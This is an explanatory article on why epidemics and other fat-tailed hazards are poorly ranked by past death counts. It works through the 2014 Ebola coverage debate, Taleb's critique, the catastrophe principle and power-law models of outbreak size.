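# Ranking rare catastrophic hazards by their possible death tolls instead of their past ones

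## Why past death counts are disputed as a measure of danger

Comparative risk assessment is the practice of ranking hazards by the harm they do, so that people know what to fear and governments know where to spend. The simplest ranking counts how many people each cause killed last year, or over the last few decades. This works well for heart disease, road crashes and falls, because next year's number will look much like last year's. Epidemics and wars are harder to rank because they kill few people in most years and occasionally kill millions, so a count from quiet years can leave out nearly all the harm they can do. A public argument over how much this matters began in the autumn of 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

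By the end of October 2014, Ebola had killed nearly 5,000 people worldwide and one in the United States. Kopytoff (2014), in *5 things that will kill you before Ebola does*, compared the single American death with the yearly deaths from cigarettes (more than 480,000), car crashes (33,783 in 2011) and falls from ladders at work (113 in 2011), and told readers they would be far better off worrying about those. Borenstein (2014), in *The real threat Americans face from Ebola is the anxiety*, repeated a joke that more Americans had married Kim Kardashian (three) than had caught Ebola on American soil (two). Frank Bruni's *New York Times* column, discussed in Knight Science Journalism's *Suppose 50,000 Americans died of Ebola every year*, made the comparison with influenza, which kills between 3,000 and 50,000 Americans a year.

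### What the counts were for

These writers were responding to a real mistake. RAND's *How the Public Perceives Ebola Risk in the United States* (2015) describes a survey that asked 1,413 adults in the last week of October 2014 to estimate their own chance of getting Ebola in the next six months. About one in six put it above 10 percent, and about another one in six put it between 2 and 10 percent. A 10 percent chance for everyone would have meant about 30 million American cases. The country had four confirmed cases by the end of that month, according to *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (Towers, Afzal and colleagues, 2015).

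News coverage probably increased fear of Ebola. Towers and colleagues compared the daily number of Ebola videos from two news networks with Ebola searches and tweets, and estimated that each video prompted tens of thousands of searches and tweets. Their model accounts for 65 to 76 percent of the variation. The evidence on timing is weaker. The number of videos on one day did not significantly predict the number of tweets mentioning Ebola the next day (p = 0.11), though such a test can easily miss an effect that comes within hours. Fear can itself be harmful. Borenstein cites studies in which people who had watched more television coverage of the September 11 attacks, and who reported fear and anxiety, were three times as likely to report new heart problems.

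The same mismatch appears in ordinary years. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from fifteen causes in the United States in 2023 with the number of articles that mentioned each cause in three large news outlets. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths and got 7 percent of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people, and its share of *New York Times* coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. The concern is that readers mistake how often a cause is in the news for how often it kills, though the article does not call for newspapers to match their coverage to deaths. A table of death counts is a good way to correct that mistake.

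Death counts also record events that have happened, so producing them requires no theory of the hazard. They can be compared across causes because each death is counted only once. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* explains that the standard global estimates assign each death to a single underlying cause, using death certificates, interviews with relatives ("verbal autopsies") and statistical modelling. This is a simplification, since many people die with several diseases at once, but it prevents double counting. Any rival measure has to give up some of these advantages, and its defenders need to show what it offers in return.

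### Taleb's reply

The best-known objection came from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes on probability and is the author of *The Black Swan*. In Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb* (2014) he called the comparison of Ebola with cancer "the empiricism of the idiots". Cancer strikes at a stable rate. Ebola cases were then doubling every 20 days, and people who quoted the small American count had, he thought, no grasp of how severe a multiplicative process can be. He wanted fast action at the source, in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, including limits on travel that might look like an overreaction. (Eighteen doublings fit into a year, which would multiply the cases about 260,000 times over. No epidemic keeps that up, and this one did not, so the growth rate is a reason to act early and a poor forecast.)

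WGBH's *What's my risk of catching Ebola* (2014) illustrates his complaint. It supposes that 12 more infected travellers reach the United States in a year and that each infects two people, the average in West Africa. That makes 24 cases, "on par" with the 33 Americans whom lightning kills each year. But the calculation stops after one round of infection. If each new case also infects two people, the second round has 48 cases and the tenth has more than 12,000. Stopping after one round may have been reasonable, because American hospitals could isolate patients and the virus needs direct contact with bodily fluids to spread. In that case, though, the reassurance comes from the hospitals' ability to stop transmission, and the comparison with lightning adds nothing to it.

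Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues that if a newspaper reported the sudden deaths of 2 billion people, Ebola would be a more likely cause than smoking, diabetes or getting tangled in bedsheets. He uses this example to support his Principle 3.2, that one should never compare a multiplicative, fat-tailed process with a thin-tailed one, particularly one that has Chernoff bounds. These bounds limit the probability that a sum will be far from its average, and they shrink exponentially as the distance grows. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, apply the rule to policy by arguing that deaths from infectious disease should not be ranked with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders.

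Bruni's comparison of influenza with Ebola does not breach Principle 3.2, because both diseases pass from person to person and the principle allows comparisons between contagious diseases.

### Three claims that the reply runs together

Taleb moves within a page from the newspaper question to the conclusion that people worry too much about diabetes and too little about Ebola. There are three separate claims on that page:

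1. If a huge number of people died suddenly, the cause would almost certainly be a hazard in which harm breeds further harm.
2. Averages of past deaths misstate hazards of this kind.
3. Hazards of this kind deserve more concern than they get.

Taleb's newspaper question supports only the claim about causes. Readers have to assume the 2 billion deaths and explain them, so their answer doesn't show how likely such a day is. Suppose the explanation is certain to be an epidemic. If the chance of the event is 1 in 10,000 a year, it adds 200,000 deaths a year to the long-run average, but if the chance is 1 in 10 billion, it adds one death every five years. A reader can give Taleb the answer he wants in both cases, even though they call for very different budgets.

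Whether past averages mislead depends on how long the records are and how much of the total harm comes from events too rare to appear in them. In 2014 HuffPost divided one American death by a population of 316 million and gave the result as the current odds of dying of Ebola. The article acknowledged that the number could change, but its method still treats a count from a few weeks as a probability. Taleb notes that in the distribution behind the familiar "80/20" pattern, where a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, 92 percent of observations fall below the true average. Someone who estimates that average from only a few observations will usually guess too low, and will guess far too high if the sample happens to include one of the extremely large values.

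Even if a hazard's average death toll is badly misstated, a proper estimate may still be lower than the toll from diabetes. Showing that the average is wrong therefore doesn't establish how much concern the hazard deserves. That also requires a probability for the large event, some idea of what a given effort would prevent, and a view on whether a million deaths at once are worse than a million spread over decades. Kopytoff's opposing argument has the same gap. Cigarettes kill 480,000 people a year, which is an excellent reason to worry about them, but it doesn't settle how much effort Ebola deserves while the outbreak is still small.

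The dispute is also partly about whether danger means the risk to one person or to a whole population. Taleb grants that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a single person's risk of dying from it might have been no greater than the risk of drowning in a swimming pool. He objects to treating that as a statement about what could happen to a whole population. A health ministry that planned around one Ebola death could have underestimated the danger to the country, even though the American in the RAND survey who feared a 10 percent chance of Ebola overestimated his own risk.

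### Distributions and their tails

A *distribution* gives the possible values of an uncertain quantity together with their probabilities. For example, the number of people one Ebola patient infects varies, and epidemiologists usually summarise it by its average, R0 (pronounced "R nought"). An average of two could mean that every patient infects two people, or that 49 patients in 50 infect nobody and the fiftieth infects a hundred. NECSI, a research institute for complex systems, also replied to the official reassurances in *Why public health officials underestimate the risk of Ebola in US*, arguing along these lines that officials had looked at the average and overlooked the variation around it.

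The *tail* of a distribution is the part that covers the largest outcomes. The easiest way to describe it is with the *exceedance probability*, the chance that an outcome is larger than a stated size. The two kinds of hazard differ in how quickly this chance falls as the size increases. In the table, x is a large distance above the average, and both columns start from the same chance of exceeding it.

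| Size of outcome | Chance of a larger one under a bell curve | Chance of a larger one under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 in 741 | 1 in 741 |
| 2x | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2,960 |
| 4x | 1 in 6 × 10³² | 1 in 11,900 |

For the bell curve, which human height roughly follows, x is three standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. In the power-law column, doubling the size divides the chance by four, as in Taleb's illustration with wealth, where one person in 1,000 owns more than 4 million, one in 4,000 more than 8 million, and one in 16,000 more than 16 million. An outcome four times as large as x is practically impossible under the bell curve but only sixteen times rarer than x under the power law.

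A quantity is *thin-tailed* if its exceedance probability falls at least as fast as an exponential, which means that every further step of a fixed length cuts the chance by at least some fixed proportion. The bell curve falls faster still. A quantity is *fat-tailed* if its tail follows a power law:

$$P(X > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Here X is the uncertain quantity, C is a constant, and α (alpha) is the *tail exponent*. Doubling the size divides the chance by 2^α, which is 4 when α is 2, as in the table, and 2 when α is 1. A smaller α therefore means a fatter tail. Cirillo and Taleb instead report ξ (xi), which is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail.

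When α drops to 1, outcomes between 1 and 2 million are twice as likely as outcomes between 2 and 4 million but half as large, so both bands add the same amount to the average. Each further doubling adds that amount again, so the average is infinite if there is no largest possible size. Death tolls cannot exceed the world's population, so their average is finite, but it depends heavily on events that nobody has yet seen.

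### Deaths in a year and deaths in an event

"Deaths from a disease" can refer to two different quantities, each with its own tail. Mortality tables give the number of people a cause kills in a year. Cirillo and Taleb use the death toll of an event, counting everyone who died in one epidemic, however many years it lasted, and leaving out epidemics that killed fewer than 1,000 people. For heart attacks and diabetes, only the yearly figure is useful, because each death is a separate event with a toll of one.

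Yearly death counts can be a misleading measure of a hazard's danger. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* puts COVID-19 at 0.9 million deaths in 2023, down from much higher numbers at the peak of the pandemic, and ranks it as the fourteenth leading cause worldwide. The rank is correct for 2023, but no single year's table shows the pandemic's full death toll.

Past death counts and possible death tolls are both related to a hazard's *expected deaths*, its long-run average number of deaths a year. This equals the average number of events per year multiplied by the average toll of an event. For example, a kind of epidemic that comes once in 50 years on average and kills 5 million people each time has expected deaths of 100,000 a year. A 20-year record has about two chances in three of containing no such epidemic, and then the observed average is zero. If the record contains at least one, the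 observed average is at least 250,000, so no 20-year record can give the correct figure. The error in this example comes only from the epidemic's rarity, because the toll is the same every time. When tolls have a fat tail, the size of the next event is uncertain as well.

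## The catastrophe principle: one very large event or many ordinary ones

Taleb's newspaper question involves inferring the cause of a huge total. Probability theory has an exact result about this kind of inference. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, introduces it with a lecturer who asks 50 students for their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000. The average height of six feet is high, probably because many of the students are slightly over six feet. One giant couldn't explain it, since even someone 8 feet 3 inches tall would add less than three feet more than an ordinary student. But one student probably has about a million of the followers.

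Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (2022), call the pattern in the heights the *conspiracy principle*, because many slightly large terms combine to make a large sum, and the pattern in the followers the *catastrophe principle*. They illustrate the catastrophe principle with real data on earthquakes, which killed an estimated 320,627 people in 2010 and 22,053 in 2011, far more than in other recent years. A single earthquake in Haiti caused about 99 percent of the 2010 deaths, and the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan caused about 95 percent of the 2011 deaths. These two years only illustrate the principle, which predicts that one disaster will cause nearly all the deaths in an extreme year.

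### The exact statement

Take n independent quantities, none of them negative, that all have the same distribution. Call their sum S and the largest of them M. The distribution satisfies the catastrophe principle if

$$\frac{P(M > x)}{P(S > x)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

If the largest term exceeds x, the sum does too, so this ratio is the share of sums above x that contain at least one term above x. As x grows, the share approaches 100 percent under the catastrophe principle and zero under the conspiracy principle.

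A distribution is *subexponential* if the chance of a large sum approaches n times the chance that one given term is large:

$$P(S > x) \sim n\,P(X > x)$$

(The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.) The condition restates the catastrophe principle. For any distribution, if each term has a chance p of exceeding x, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when p is small. If the distribution is subexponential, the sum has no other likely way of exceeding x, so its chance of doing so is also close to np. Nair and colleagues explain that if the condition holds for two terms, it holds for any fixed number.

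The class includes the power laws and the log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The principle is also called the *single big jump*, and *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) reports that researchers disagree about its exact definition. Some use the name whenever one term dominates, which can happen even with certain unusual thin-tailed distributions. The common thin-tailed distributions all satisfy the conspiracy principle.

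### Why totals split evenly or unevenly

Suppose two independent quantities have to add up to at least 10. They could do it with 5 and 5, or with 10 and nearly nothing. Which is likelier depends on how fast the tail falls, and the Weibull family of distributions makes the comparison easy, because one number, k, sets the speed. In its simplest form the chance of exceeding x is

$$P(X > x) = e^{-x^k}$$

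With k = 2, the tail falls quickly. The chance that both terms exceed 5 is e⁻⁵⁰ (5² + 5² = 50), and the chance that a given term exceeds 10 is e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the even split is vastly more probable. With k = ½, the tail falls slowly. The exponents are about −4.5 for the even split and −3.2 for the single large term, which makes the single term almost four times as likely. With k = 1, the exponential distribution, both exponents are −10 and the two chances are equal. Subexponential tails are named for this borderline because they fall more slowly than an exponential.

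Taleb makes the same comparison for the bell curve. A 3-sigma event, more than three standard deviations above the average, has a chance of 1 in 741, so two independent ones have a chance of about 1.8 in a million. A single 6-sigma event has a chance of about 1 in a billion, which makes the pair roughly 1,850 times likelier. He notes in a footnote that this is a simplification, because two 3-sigma events are only one of many ways for two terms to total more than 6 sigma. The full calculation leads to the same conclusion. The sum of two terms exceeds 6 sigma with probability 1.1 in 100,000, and at least one term exceeds 6 sigma with probability 2 in a billion, so fewer than one in 5,000 of these large sums contain a 6-sigma term.

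For a power law, by contrast, one outcome of twice the size is more likely than two of the original size. With a tail exponent of 2, doubling the size divides the chance by 4, while requiring a second independent outcome of the original size divides it by 741. The single large outcome is about 185 times as likely as the pair.

### Working out the shares

The share of large sums that contain one dominant term can be calculated exactly for two simple distributions. Start with two independent Pareto terms (the Pareto is the standard power-law distribution), with minimum 1 and tail exponent 1, so that P(X > x) = 1/x. The chance that at least one exceeds 200 is

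$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^2 = 0.009975$$

For the sum, look at one of the terms. If it is above 199, the total passes 200 whatever the other term is, because the other is at least 1. If it has some smaller value y, the other term must exceed 200 − y, which has a chance of 1/(200 − y). Adding up these cases, each weighted by how likely y is, gives the following for a general threshold x:

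$$P(S > x) = \frac{1}{x-1} + \int_1^{x-1} \frac{dy}{y^2(x-y)} = \frac{2}{x} + \frac{2\ln(x-1)}{x^2}$$

At x = 200, the probability that the sum exceeds x is 0.010265, and the probability that at least one term exceeds x by itself is 0.009975. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.97, so about 97 percent of sums above 200 contain a term that is above 200 by itself.

Two independent exponential terms with mean 1, so that P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, can have a sum above 20 in two ways. The first term exceeds 20 by itself with probability e⁻²⁰. If the first term has a smaller value y, the second must exceed 20 − y. The density at y is e⁻ʸ and the probability for the second term is e^−(20−y), so their product is e⁻²⁰ for every y. Adding this up over the range from 0 to 20 gives 20e⁻²⁰, so the total probability is 21e⁻²⁰. The probability that at least one term exceeds 20 is almost exactly 2e⁻²⁰, which is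 2/21, or about 10 percent, of that total.

| Sum exceeds | Share with one term above the threshold, Pareto | Share with one term above the threshold, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 10% |
| 200 | 97% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

Since the product doesn't depend on y, a given exponential total is equally likely to split in any proportion. The exponential therefore satisfies only the weak form of the conspiracy principle. Nair and colleagues also prove a stronger version, that the two terms contribute about equally to an extreme sum, for thin-tailed Weibull distributions with k above 1.

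### What counts as one event

The number of epidemics or earthquakes varies from year to year, while the formulas above assume a fixed number of terms. Nair and colleagues show that this makes little difference if the number of events is itself thin-tailed and doesn't depend on their sizes. The fixed n is then replaced by the average number of events. If three epidemics start in an average year, and each has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of killing more than a million people, the chance that together they kill more than a million is about 3 in 1,000. (The approximation improves as the threshold rises.)

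The choice of unit matters more. If each person who dies in an epidemic is a separate term, every term equals one, so none can dominate the total. The fat tail is then in the number of terms. Nair and colleagues also cover this case. When the terms are thin-tailed and their number follows a power law, an extreme total comes from an extreme number of terms. The catastrophe principle applies to epidemics only if we group the deaths by outbreak. This grouping makes sense because each infection comes from an earlier one, whereas two heart attacks in the same town are usually unrelated.

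### Lundberg, Cramér and insurance

Taleb traces the catastrophe principle to the actuary Filip Lundberg, who worked on the risk of ruin in the early twentieth century, and to Harald Cramér, who formalised the theory in the 1930s. Both did study how insurers are ruined, but Cramér's 1938 theorem is about thin-tailed claims. According to Nair and colleagues, it shows how quickly the chance of a ruinous total falls as the number of claims grows. Its proof also shows that, when ruin happens, the claims behave as if they all came from a slightly worse distribution, with an average just high enough to produce the bad total. V. P. Chistyakov introduced the subexponential class in 1964, and researchers later recognised its importance for insurance.

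The *Cramér condition* separates the two theories. It requires the average of e^(rX) to be finite for some positive r. Thin-tailed claims normally meet it. Subexponential claims fail it for every positive r, because the probability of large claims falls too slowly to offset the growth of e^(rX).

An example shows what the condition is worth to an insurer. Suppose each policy produces one claim a year, the average claim is 1, and the insurer holds 2 per policy. With 100 policies it is ruined if claims exceed 200. If the claims are exponential, the Chernoff bound puts the chance of ruin below 1 in 20 trillion. If they follow a Pareto distribution with the same average and a tail exponent of 2, ruin most likely comes from a single claim that is large enough to use up the whole surplus of 100. The chance of that is

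$$n\,P(X > 100) = 100 \times \frac{1}{4 \times 100^2} = \frac{1}{400}$$

Writing ten times as many policies reduces this only to about 1 in 4,000, but it lowers the bound for the exponential claims to less than 1 in 10¹³³.

Insurance can work for some fat-tailed risks, although Taleb concludes that it works only where tails are thin. With a tail exponent above 1, pooling still reduces the chance of ruin, though slowly, and an insurer can hold larger reserves or cap what it pays on each claim. Actuaries do work with such claims, and *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) describes subexponential distributions as an ideal choice for modelling ruin. Taleb is right that nobody should write an uncapped contract if a catastrophe is possible, but a cap protects only the insurer. Losses above it fall on someone else, and a government responsible for a whole population has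 nobody to pass them to.

### Adding epidemics to chronic disease

The catastrophe principle concerns terms from one distribution. It implies that if epidemics kill an extraordinary number of people in some century, one epidemic probably caused most of those deaths. It doesn't tell us whether an extraordinary number of deaths from all causes would come from epidemics or from heart disease, because the two have different distributions. So the argument so far doesn't justify Taleb's rule against comparing epidemics with falls from ladders.

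The missing step is a result about sums of unlike quantities. Let D be thin-tailed and let E be subexponential and independent of D. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, in *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions*, prove a general theorem that includes the following case:

$$P(D + E > x) \sim P(E > x)$$

At large enough tolls, the total has the same tail as E alone. The total can exceed x in two ways. In the first, D is about its usual size and E makes up the rest. E then has to exceed x minus an ordinary amount, which is hardly likelier than exceeding x itself, because a fat tail falls so slowly at large sizes. With a tail exponent of 2, for example, a toll above 99 million is only 2 percent likelier than a toll above 100 million. In the second, D is itself enormous, but the chance of that is negligible compared with the chance that E is. The theorem also holds for several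 lighter-tailed terms, so adding deaths from cancer, road crashes and falls to those from heart disease doesn't change the result.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a year's deaths. Suppose chronic disease kills 40 million people in an average year, and the yearly totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500,000. (If the deaths were all independent, the standard deviation would be only about 6,000, so the larger figure allows amply for bad winters and recessions.) Suppose also that a major epidemic occurs in one year in 100, always kills at least a million people, and has a death toll with a tail exponent of 2. How likely is a year with 10 million more deaths than chronic disease usually causes?

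Chronic disease alone would need a 20-sigma year to cause 10 million extra deaths, which has a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10⁸⁸. An epidemic alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that many. The chance for the two combined is about 1 in 9,925. The small increase comes from years in which an epidemic causes slightly fewer than 10 million deaths and deaths from chronic disease are a little above average. Practically every year with 10 million extra deaths therefore includes a huge epidemic.

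So Taleb's answer to the newspaper question is correct under these assumptions. Under the same assumptions, though, epidemics kill an average of only 20,000 people a year (a 1 percent chance of an epidemic that kills 2 million on average). Chronic disease kills 40 million a year on average, 2,000 times as many, but causes almost none of the extreme years.

### Where the result stops

All of these results are *asymptotic*, meaning that they hold as x grows without limit, and they don't specify how large x has to be. This is why the example above measured deaths from their usual level. Applied to the raw total, the formula would equate the chance of more than 50 million deaths with the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 50 million, which is 1 in 250,000. The true chance is about 1 in 10,000, or 25 times higher. At 4 billion deaths the error is only about 2 percent, because the usual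 40 million is a small part of the total. Distributions also differ in how soon the principle becomes accurate. Taleb points out that a log-normal with little spread looks thin-tailed over most of its range. The size of the human population also eventually cuts off every distribution of death tolls.

Independence matters most between the events whose tolls have fat tails. If two tolls were always equal, both would be large whenever either was, and no single event would dominate. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) studies milder cases, in which the terms are independent once some shared background condition is known. The single-big-jump principle still holds in many of these cases, but in one example a single jump explains a large sum only some of the time. A war that spread disease could be a case like this, since the worst years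 might then contain both a catastrophic war and a catastrophic epidemic.

Dependence between chronic disease and epidemics is a smaller problem. If chronic deaths are thin-tailed and epidemic tolls follow a power law, the total has the same tail as the epidemic tolls however the two are related, because chronic deaths can't become large enough to change it. But chronic deaths might not be thin-tailed, for example if an epidemic filled the hospitals and heart patients died in proportion to its toll. The extreme years would still be epidemic years, but counting only deaths from infection would understate how many people the epidemic killed.

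Like the newspaper question, the principle does not show how often extreme totals occur. If major epidemics were 1,000 times rarer in the example, a year with 10 million extra deaths would still almost certainly be due to an epidemic.

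## Classifying a hazard by whether one death makes another more likely

In the example with chronic disease and epidemics, epidemics were assumed to have the fat tail. For a real hazard, analysts have to work out which kind of tail it has, and past totals are a poor place to start. Taleb points out that a single 20-sigma event rules out a thin tail, but no number of quiet years can establish one, because fat-tailed hazards also have long quiet spells. He makes an exception for cases where we understand the process very well. So it makes sense to ask how the deaths happen before counting them.

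The most important property of a hazard is whether a death, or its cause, makes further deaths more likely. In an *independent hazard*, one death doesn't change the chance of another. In a *multiplicative hazard*, harm already done raises the chance or size of further harm, as when patients infect their nurses. Some hazards fit neither description, such as a dam failure, which can drown thousands of people even though none of the deaths causes another.

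### Independent deaths

Suppose an average of 4,000 people drown in a country each year, the drownings are unrelated, and the underlying rate never changes. The yearly number then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 63, so 19 years out of 20 will have between roughly 3,880 and 4,120 drownings.

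How likely is a year with 8,000? The Chernoff bound gives a ceiling. Call the yearly number S and its average μ, and pick any positive number ω. S reaches 2μ exactly when e^(ωS) reaches e^(2μω), and the chance that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. For a Poisson count the average of e^(ωS) is e^(μ(e^ω − 1)), so

$$P(S \ge 2\mu) \le e^{\mu(e^{\omega}-1)-2\mu\omega}$$

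The right-hand side is smallest when ω = ln 2, which turns it into (e/4)^μ. With μ = 4,000 that is about 10⁻⁶⁷¹.

This is the chance that drownings double by luck alone, and it holds only in a model where the rate stays at 4,000 forever. If a country recorded 8,000 drownings, the explanation would be a hot summer, a flood, a sunken ferry or a new way of filling in death certificates. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the rate itself doubles is more than 10⁶⁶⁰ times larger than the chance of a doubling by luck. Taleb similarly argues that someone who reports a ten-sigma event has probably used the wrong distribution.

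The calculation is still useful because it shows that the risk of an extreme year comes from changes in the rate, not from chance. Weather might change the drowning rate by half, and a boom in cheap pools might double it over a decade, but it is hard to think of anything that would raise it from 4,000 to 4 million a year. Drownings don't raise the rate either, and Taleb remarks that a neighbour's drowning, if anything, makes other people less likely to drown.

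### Contagion and the reproduction number

The simplest model of contagion is a *branching process*, which *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) develops from first principles. Each case produces a random number of new cases, independently of the others. (Francis Galton posed the problem because he wondered why prominent families died out, and scientists at Los Alamos later used the same mathematics for neutrons in a chain reaction.) The average number of new cases each case produces is the *reproduction number*, R, which equals R0 until people gain immunity or take precautions. Starting from one case, the expected number of new cases in round t of infection is R^t.

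If R, the average number of people each patient infects, is 1 or less, the outbreak is certain to die out, except in the artificial case where every patient infects exactly one other. If R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out. Suppose each patient has two chances to infect someone, and each succeeds with probability 0.75, so that R is 1.5. The probability x that the outbreak dies out must satisfy x = (0.25 + 0.75x)², because each chance must either fail or start a branch that itself dies out. The probability is the smaller solution, 1/9. In the model, the other eight in nine outbreaks grow without limit.

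For R below 1, Corral and Font-Clos derive how the total number of cases varies. The probability of an outbreak with exactly n cases falls roughly as

$$\frac{e^{-n/c}}{n^{3/2}}$$

where c is a cut-off size that depends on R. For outbreaks much smaller than c, the exponential hardly matters and the sizes look like a power law. Above c the exponential takes over, and outbreaks ten times as large as c practically never happen. The table gives values for the same example with two chances per patient.

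| Reproduction number | Average size of an outbreak | Cut-off size c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | infinite | none |

So a contagious disease can be thin-tailed, although if R is just under 1, it would take a very long record to notice. When R is exactly 1, the cut-off disappears and the distribution is a pure power law. Its tail exponent is 1/2, compared with 3/2 for the probability of a single size, because the tail sums the probabilities of all larger sizes.

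Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, suggests how epidemics might end up with a reproduction number (R) close to 1 without a coincidence. An outbreak with R above 1 grows until people notice and fight it, which brings R down towards 1 and perhaps slightly below. He would then expect large tolls to have a tail exponent of about 1/2. He calls the argument highly idealised, and it depends on control measures that work just well enough to keep R near 1.

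### From growth and stopping to a power law

A power law can also arise more simply, without R settling at any particular value. Suppose the death toll starts at N₀ and grows exponentially at rate r, reaching N₀e^(rt) after t days. Suppose also that each day there is the same small chance s that something such as a quarantine, a vaccine or a change of season ends the growth for good. The chance that growth lasts longer than t days is then e^(−st).

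The final toll X exceeds x only if growth lasts long enough to get there, which takes ln(x/N₀)/r days. Therefore

$$P(X > x) = e^{-s\ln(x/N_0)/r} = \left(\frac{x}{N_0}\right)^{-s/r}$$

This is a power law with α = s/r. It arises because longer growth is exponentially rarer, while the toll increases exponentially with time. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces the idea to Willis and Yule, who applied it in 1922 to the geographical distribution of plants and animals.

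Taleb's figure for Ebola was a doubling every 20 days, so r is about 3.5 percent a day. The table shows how two different stopping rates would change the outcome.

| Stopping rate | Average duration of growth | Tail exponent | Chance of growing 1,000-fold | Chance of growing a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a day | 20 days | 1.44 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 450 million |
| 2.5% a day | 40 days | 0.72 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 21,000 |

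Halving the stopping rate from 5 to 2.5 percent a day makes a million-fold increase more than 20,000 times as likely and takes α from above 1 to below it. The average final toll is about 3.3 times the starting toll at 5 percent, but at 2.5 percent it would be infinite if the population were unlimited. α equals 1 when s equals r, at 3.5 percent a day. Because α depends only on the ratio of s to r, halving the growth rate raises it as much as doubling the stopping rate.

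Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19 cases*, tested a version of this mechanism on confirmed cases in 2,121 US counties. Nothing had stopped yet when they counted, on 31 March 2020. Their random time was instead how long the virus had been in each county. They first checked that growth was multiplicative, and found that a county's growth on a given day had almost nothing to do with how many cases it already had. From the growth rates and the ages of the outbreaks, they calculated a tail exponent of 0.936. The case counts themselves gave 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081. (The bare ratio s/r comes to about 1.0 with their fitted distributions; growth that varies from day to day fattens the tail slightly.)

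This is good evidence that the mechanism works as the algebra predicts, though the agreement is so much closer than the standard error that it must be partly luck. It is weaker evidence about epidemics in general, because the test covers only cases of one virus in one month and doesn't show that whole epidemics end at random at a constant rate.

Multiplicative growth does not guarantee a power law either. Beare and Toda note that if growth fluctuates randomly but every outbreak lasts the same length of time, the standard model gives a log-normal distribution instead. The catastrophe principle also holds for the log-normal.

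### Thin-tailed growth rates, fat-tailed tolls

The logarithm of the factor by which a toll grows is the growth rate multiplied by the duration. The derivation above held the rate fixed and let the duration vary. In an appendix to his book, Taleb instead fixes the duration and lets the rate vary between epidemics according to an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed. By the same algebra, the tolls follow a power law. In his simulation of a million draws, one enormous value dominates the statistics of the tolls, even though the growth rates look unremarkable.

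Taleb argues that a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the toll. Suppose a forecaster thinks deaths double every 20 days when they really double every 18. After 300 days she expects a 33,000-fold increase, but the true increase is 104,000-fold. Taleb concludes that policy should rest on the statistics of extremes or on plain precaution, and that epidemiological models are for research. That seems too strong, because most decisions about hospital beds or quarantines concern the next few weeks, and after 40 days the same mistake would put the true figure only 17 percent above her forecast.

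Exponential growth also slows as fewer people remain to infect. Beare and Toda could ignore this because fewer than 0.06 percent of Americans were confirmed cases at the end of March 2020, but it matters later in an epidemic. With their R0 estimate of 2.35, new infections in the simplest model begin to fall once 57 percent of people have had the disease, even if nobody changes their behaviour. A power law that arises from growth and stopping therefore holds only between the starting toll and some natural limit. *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases* (2020) likewise concludes that case counts most likely follow a truncated power law.

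The stopping rate probably isn't constant either. Bar-Yam (2014), in *Why are public health authorities not concerned about Ebola in the US?*, observes that officials had more than 100 potential contacts to trace when Dallas had a single Ebola patient. With 100 patients, they might have had 10,000. If tracing stops outbreaks, the chance of stopping one falls as it grows, which makes the tail fatter than s/r would suggest. Corral expects large outbreaks to provoke stronger measures, which would make the tail thinner. Either effect could be larger, depending on the disease and the country.

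### One cause, many deaths

A risk can be small for every individual but large for the population, as with a dam failure. In a hypothetical city of a million people, each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drowning in a swimming pool this year. A dam upstream has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, and if it fails, it will kill 10,000 residents at random. Each resident's chance of dying in the flood is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, the same as the chance of drowning in a pool. Each hazard also has 10 expected deaths a year.

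The two hazards differ greatly in their chance of a terrible year. If the pool drownings are independent, the chance of 100 or more is below 1 in 10⁶⁰, while the chance of 10,000 deaths from the dam is 1 in 1,000. Someone who hears that a neighbour has drowned in a pool learns nothing about their own danger, but if the neighbour died in the flood, they should raise their own chance of dying in it from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That danger comes from the flood, not from the neighbour's death. The correlation between any two residents' deaths from the dam is only about 0.01, but across a million people it makes the standard deviation of the yearly toll 100 times larger than it is for the pools.

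Taleb's objection to comparing early COVID-19 with swimming pools rests on the same difference. Contagion also raises an ethical issue, because someone who catches a disease may pass it on. If R is 0.9, each infection leads to an average of nine more, so a person who considers only their own risk leaves out nine tenths of the harm.

Common causes also complicate the claim that a huge sudden toll would come from a multiplicative hazard, since a large asteroid could kill billions of people without contagion. The possible toll from a common cause depends on the size of the cause. A dam failure can kill at most the people downstream, and a contaminated medicine can kill at most the people who take it before someone notices. Both events are rare enough for past averages to be misleading, but their possible death tolls are limited.

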